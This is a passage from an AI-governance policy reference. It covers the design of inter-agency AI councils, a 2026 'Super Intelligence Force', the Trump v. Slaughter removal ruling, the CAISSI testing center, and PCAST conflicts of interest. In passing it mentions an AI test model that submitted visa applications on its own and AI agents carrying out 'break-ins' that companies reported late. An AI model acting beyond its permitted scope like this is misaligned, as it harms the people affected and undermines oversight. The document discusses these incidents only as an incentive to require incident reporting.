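The set of duties below is this reference's own synthesis, not a proposal by any government or organization. The first four duties are the most important because they deal with late warnings and forgotten advice. A voluntary forum could adopt all of them except the permanent gateway, which needs a law.

| Duty | Suggested rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency meetings** | Deputies talk within 72 hours of an incident report, or when any two members ask after a credible public report | Strong on timing: quarterly meetings mean an average wait of 46 days. The Hugging Face attack shows why the trigger must be broader than the legal definition |
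| **Information gateway** | Members receive incident reports by default; permanent, with a review after three years | The gaps in the state acts and the lapse of the 2015 cybersecurity act; no direct evidence yet from frontier AI |
| **Replies** | 90 days, or 14 if urgent, signed by the agency's head | Encouraging record in transportation safety, but no proof of cause |
| **Register** | Public list of open recommendations; the secretariat checks before closing one | GAO's experience and Britain's failure to act on the 2004 exercise |
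| **Secretariat** | Permanent staff, including a few engineers, with each agency's contribution fixed | Suggestive: the contrast between Australia's council and the DRCF |
| **Regular meetings** | Four a year, never more than 100 days apart | Arithmetic; evidence that meetings alone change decisions is weak |
| **Attendance** | Heads twice a year and when their agency is the subject; otherwise a deputy who can commit the agency | Weak and mixed |
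| **Minutes** | Published within a month, with attendance, decisions and dissents | One good study, of a central bank's transcripts |
| **Annual report** | Missing powers, near misses and both reporting intervals, with a confidential annex | The narrow scope of California's report and the 84 days in the Medicare case |
| **Review** | Independent review after three years, followed by a debate in the legislature | Mostly judgment; the 2015 act's lapse is a warning against automatic expiry |

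## Whether a council can be independent of the government that appoints it

A council can meet on time, publish its minutes and collect every reply, and still tell the president only what he wants to hear. When its members agree, outsiders need to know whether the evidence persuaded them or they were worried about being dismissed. The council on AI that President Trump created in October 2026 is a practical test, because he can dismiss all four of its leaders at will.

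### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 on Truth Social, his social media site. The name comes from an order he signed five days earlier directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk, the force coordinates the government's approach to AI and its dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

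Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. According to Trump's post, quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, they report to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

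The other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Wiles therefore both belongs to the group and receives its advice. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, are "external participants" who don't represent a government department.

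Congress did not create the force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces it to the September 29 executive order, but the order's sections on purpose and implementation, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, deal only with the change of name. The force seems to rest on the president's announcement and a charter its members adopted at their first official meeting on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that adopting the charter started a 120-day period for the force's work, ending on February 12, 2027.

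According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's report must cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. The force can consider existing statutes and steps Congress might take, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. After 120 days, its work can continue or pass to a government agency.

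Press accounts of the charter mention no power to make rules, inspect, fine or give orders. The force recommends improvements that agencies can make under their existing authority. The FTC still decides whether to sue a developer, the Pentagon chooses its suppliers, and Kupor's office sets hiring policy for much of the government. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies but has no authority over AI companies. Reuters's description of the force as "a group of advisers" fits, though Senator Mark Warner complained in October that nobody yet knew what authority Clayton's new role would have.

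The force is therefore an advisory coordinating body, legally closer to a voluntary forum than to a statutory council. But its members can do far more than those of a typical forum, because they include the people who would carry out any recommendation Trump likes.

### The force's first two months

The force has worked mostly by persuading companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told AI companies that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". They did not say what would happen to a company that notified them late, and according to the White House, no new laws or rules were discussed at the October 15 meeting.

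The leaders then divided some of the work. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the White House accord, a voluntary pledge that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

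Michael reported progress on national standards for these warnings when the force met on November 12. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reuters noted that the 2015 law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire again in December. The force can recommend renewing the law, but only Congress can renew it.

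On December 3 members of the force met the accord's signatories and agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding.

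Specific dates are better than a general pledge, because journalists and legislators can check in January whether each company has an auditor. They will find it harder to tell whether the auditor is any good, because each company hires its own, and the companies' earlier outside evaluators have had only the access the companies chose to give them.

Attorney General Todd Blanche set up the Justice Department's own task force on October 13. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force also sorts out overlaps between investigations. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they bring charges or settle a case involving AI, although ExecutiveGov reports that they can skip this step in an emergency.

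This is a reasonable way to stop two prosecutors from pursuing the same company separately. But it also gives advance notice of charges to the officials who deal with the White House's force, which is negotiating with some of the companies that prosecutors might charge. There is no public evidence that anyone has used this channel to protect a company. A written rule against passing case information to the force would reduce the risk with almost no downside.

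### The White House AI Council of 2023

President Biden had created a similar body, the White House AI Council, three years earlier. Section 12 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) placed the council in the Executive Office of the President and made it responsible for coordinating how agencies developed and carried out AI policy.

| | White House AI Council | Super Intelligence Force |
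|---|---|---|
| **Basis** | Executive order of October 30, 2023 | Presidential announcement of October 4, 2026, and a charter |
| **Main job** | Coordinate agencies as they carried out AI policy, including the order's own tasks | Coordinate AI policy and report on risks within 120 days |
| **Chair** | The president's deputy chief of staff for policy | Director of National Intelligence |
| **Members** | More than two dozen cabinet secretaries and other senior officials | The vice president, several cabinet members and other senior officials, with two outside participants |
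| **Independent regulators** | The chair could invite them | The FTC's chairman is a vice chair |
| **End** | Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 | The work can continue after 120 days or move to an agency |

The council's own output is hard to trace. Biden's order gave agencies dozens of tasks with deadlines, and when the council met in January 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due in the first 90 days. The council may have helped by asking each agency about its progress in front of the others, but agencies might have met the president's deadlines anyway. Separate recommendations or dissents from the council are hard to find, and it had no duty to publish any.

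The council lasted less than 15 months and ended when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The council's record shows how easily a new president can dispose of a council that rests on an order, and the Super Intelligence Force has no better protection. In October, Representative Trahan told CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. The council's record doesn't show that independent advice fails, because Biden designed the council to carry out his policy and not to criticize it.

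The two bodies also treat independent regulators differently. In 2023 the White House left them off the list of permanent members but let the chair invite them. In 2026 the head of one such regulator became a vice chair who reports to the president's chief of staff.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Between those two decisions, the law on independent agencies changed. Congress had allowed a president to remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, over policy rather than misconduct. She sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas writes that, as a result of the ruling, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

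The president could always dismiss the heads of most federal bodies that deal with frontier developers, including the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon, the NSA and CISA. The head of the FTC was protected, so an American council made up of these six agencies would once have had one member who could tell the White House it was wrong without risking dismissal. The head of the FTC no longer has that protection.

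In 2012, the Treasury Secretary used the Financial Stability Oversight Council to press the SEC in a dispute over money market funds. At the time, people generally assumed that the president could not dismiss SEC commissioners over policy. The dispute would probably go differently today, because a president can now replace them, which is quicker than persuading a council to publish a recommendation. This power makes coordination easier but leaves the commissioners' independent judgment less secure.

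Suppose five council members must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and each alone would be right 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time.

Now suppose that three of the members fear for their jobs and adopt the White House's view, which is also right 70 percent of the time. Those three are a majority, so the council always votes for the White House's view. It is therefore right only 70 percent of the time, and the president learns nothing new from its vote.

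The other two members still know something useful. Both disagree with the White House in 21 percent of cases, and in those cases the probability that the White House is right is

(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.063 / 0.21 = 0.3.

When both of them dissent, the majority is more likely to be wrong than right. If only the majority's decision is published, nobody outside the council will know that they dissented.

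The example is exaggerated in one respect, because officials who fear dismissal still have information to share. CISA sees attacks that the FTC doesn't, and a council can pool those facts even if nobody will contradict the president about what to do with them. Dismissing a commissioner is also politically damaging, and the Senate normally has to confirm a replacement. The ruling doesn't affect British or European regulators, or the elected attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois. Giving the states seats on a federal council would therefore add more independence now than it would have before the ruling.

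### CAISSI

An advisory council also needs facts that its members haven't adjusted to suit anyone. In the United States, many of these would have to come from the Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On November 8, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the center as being in poor condition.

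CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million per engineer, that would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since. The center has also stopped publishing its AI safety research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

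Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously about ongoing conversations, so the details may change. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI and referred instead to the Super Intelligence Force and the risk report Trump had commissioned.

Critics fear that political officials could soften or suppress the center's findings on cyberattacks or biological weapons to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that putting Clayton and Michael in charge presents model safety as a matter of national security, to be handled with discretion and secrecy, while privacy, consumer protection and civil rights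 receive less attention. Ferguson's presence partly addresses Toh's concern, because consumer protection is one of the FTC's main jobs.

The more hopeful view is that CAISI has too little money and attention to be useful where it is, and that being closer to the president could bring it both. This is plausible because formal independence has not given the center a permanent director or enough staff. Few cabinet members have a reason to defend a $10 million office, but a White House official who relied on its tests would.

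The timing also complicates the critics' argument. CAISSI had stopped publishing by August, before the reported request, so the new arrangement is unlikely to have caused the halt. But the halt shows that the center's place in Commerce was not protecting its ability to publish. The most worrying detail in the account is that the arrangement is informal. If a law or a published order made CAISSI report to the White House, Congress could ask the responsible official about any change to a finding. Under an informal arrangement, Congress may never learn whom to ask.

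### Advisers with a stake in the answer

A council can be free of the president's influence and still depend on the companies it discusses. The Super Intelligence Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) to produce the Force's main risk report. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

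The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), the order that created PCAST, allows it up to 24 members. The president appoints the members from outside the government, who are supposed to have diverse perspectives and expertise. His choices include Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AMD's Lisa Su and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team tasked with keeping the US safe*. Sacks, who takes part in the force's work, co-chairs PCAST.

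Zuckerberg runs a frontier developer, and Huang and Su run companies that sell chips to such developers. Meta and Nvidia have signed the accord the force is carrying out. The heads of two signatories could therefore help decide how much the government should worry about control of AI models and what developers should have to do about it. They know the subject well, and other members may disagree with them. But readers of the finished report will have trouble telling their expertise from their companies' interests.

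The administration's starting point is also close to what the industry wants. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would leave industry as the main vehicle for managing risks. Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report* recounts that Bessent, a member of the force, called warnings of existential risk alarmist the day before Trump announced it. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), companies had already won a concession in the June 2 executive order on pre-release reviews, whose voluntary review period fell from 90 days in an earlier version to 30. This does not prove that companies control the force, since an administration that sincerely believes regulation would help China might make the same choices.

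### Safeguards

Thomas proposes the most detailed protections, although he designed them for the board of a self-regulatory organization. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, so no president could replace them all in one term. Only the board could remove them. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. The supervising agency could veto candidates, but they would not need its confirmation.

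Fixed terms would protect a government council much less. President Biden removed a member of the council that helps run ACUS, the federal government's adviser on procedure, before the member's three-year term ended. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the removal, holding that a fixed term does not by itself limit the president's power to dismiss. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, an explicit limit on removal might not survive either, though someone who only gives advice has a better argument for protection than someone who enforces the law. Congress can avoid the problem by keeping the president out of the appointments. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, already appoints the members of a commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

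A term also makes little sense for officials who sit on a council because of their jobs. Congress can instead specify which offices have seats. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* gives the text of a law that did this for a Pentagon committee on the future of AI. The law names the members by office and makes the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chairs. If the FTC had a seat by law, a president who disliked its advice could still replace its chairman but couldn't quietly leave the agency out.

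Outside members can speak more freely because they have other careers, but PCAST shows that it also matters who chooses them. A law could reserve seats for nominees of scientific academies or state attorneys general and limit the share of members with ties to industry. The board of FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for securities brokers, has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

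The same test would work for individual topics. A PCAST member who runs a frontier developer or supplies one could submit evidence on model control but not help draft that chapter or vote on it. But many leading experts on frontier models work for frontier developers or own shares in them, so a strict rule could leave the council with people who understand the models less well. The council would keep most of this expertise if it published each member's interests and applied the rule only to the chapters those interests affect.

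Published dissents would be valuable for the reason shown in the five-member example, but an official who can be dismissed for dissenting will rarely dissent. Publishing dissents is therefore most useful on a council with some outside or state members. A law could guarantee any member a few pages in the annual report that the chair may not edit.

A law could also require a statutory council to send the same report to Congress and the president on the same day. The Super Intelligence Force submits its findings to Trump and Wiles, who can publish all, some or none of them. Officials might still clear a draft with the White House before the council adopted it, so the requirement would work best if a permanent secretariat wrote the report and kept earlier drafts. A similar duty for CAISSI would have forced someone to explain to Congress much sooner the end of its publications.

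### What distance from the president costs

The main objection to all these safeguards is that a council no president trusts may have no audience. Senior officials have little time and tend to spend it in meetings where the president's staff make decisions. If Clayton and Michael stopped attending an independent council and sent assistants instead, its reports could have no effect, even if they were excellent.

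The force's first two months partly support this objection. Within nine days of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department had set up a task force to work with the force, and seven weeks after adopting its charter, the force had dates from six of the world's most important AI companies. A council of academics would have struggled to get either. CAISSI, which had more technical knowledge but less access, had no permanent director during those months.

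But the companies had already agreed to hire auditors in September, and the president wanted them to. Access to him helps a council carry out advice he welcomes, but it may hinder advice he doesn't, because officials who value their access have a reason not to risk it. The force's advice on whether developers should have a legal duty to report incidents will be a better test of its independence. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. If the force recommends such a duty in February 2027, its members will have shown that they are willing to give him unwelcome advice. If it recommends only voluntary reporting, outsiders won't know whether it based that decision on the evidence or on the president's wishes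 unless it also publishes its reasons and any dissents.

Congress could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by dividing the work between two bodies. A council of officials close to the president could settle disputes between agencies and organize the response to an emergency, since the president's authority is most useful for those tasks. A small panel with outside members and its own staff could assess the models' risks, identify powers the agencies lack, and report to Congress and the president at the same time. The panel would need a legal right to CAISI's test results, because it could not afford to repeat the tests itself.
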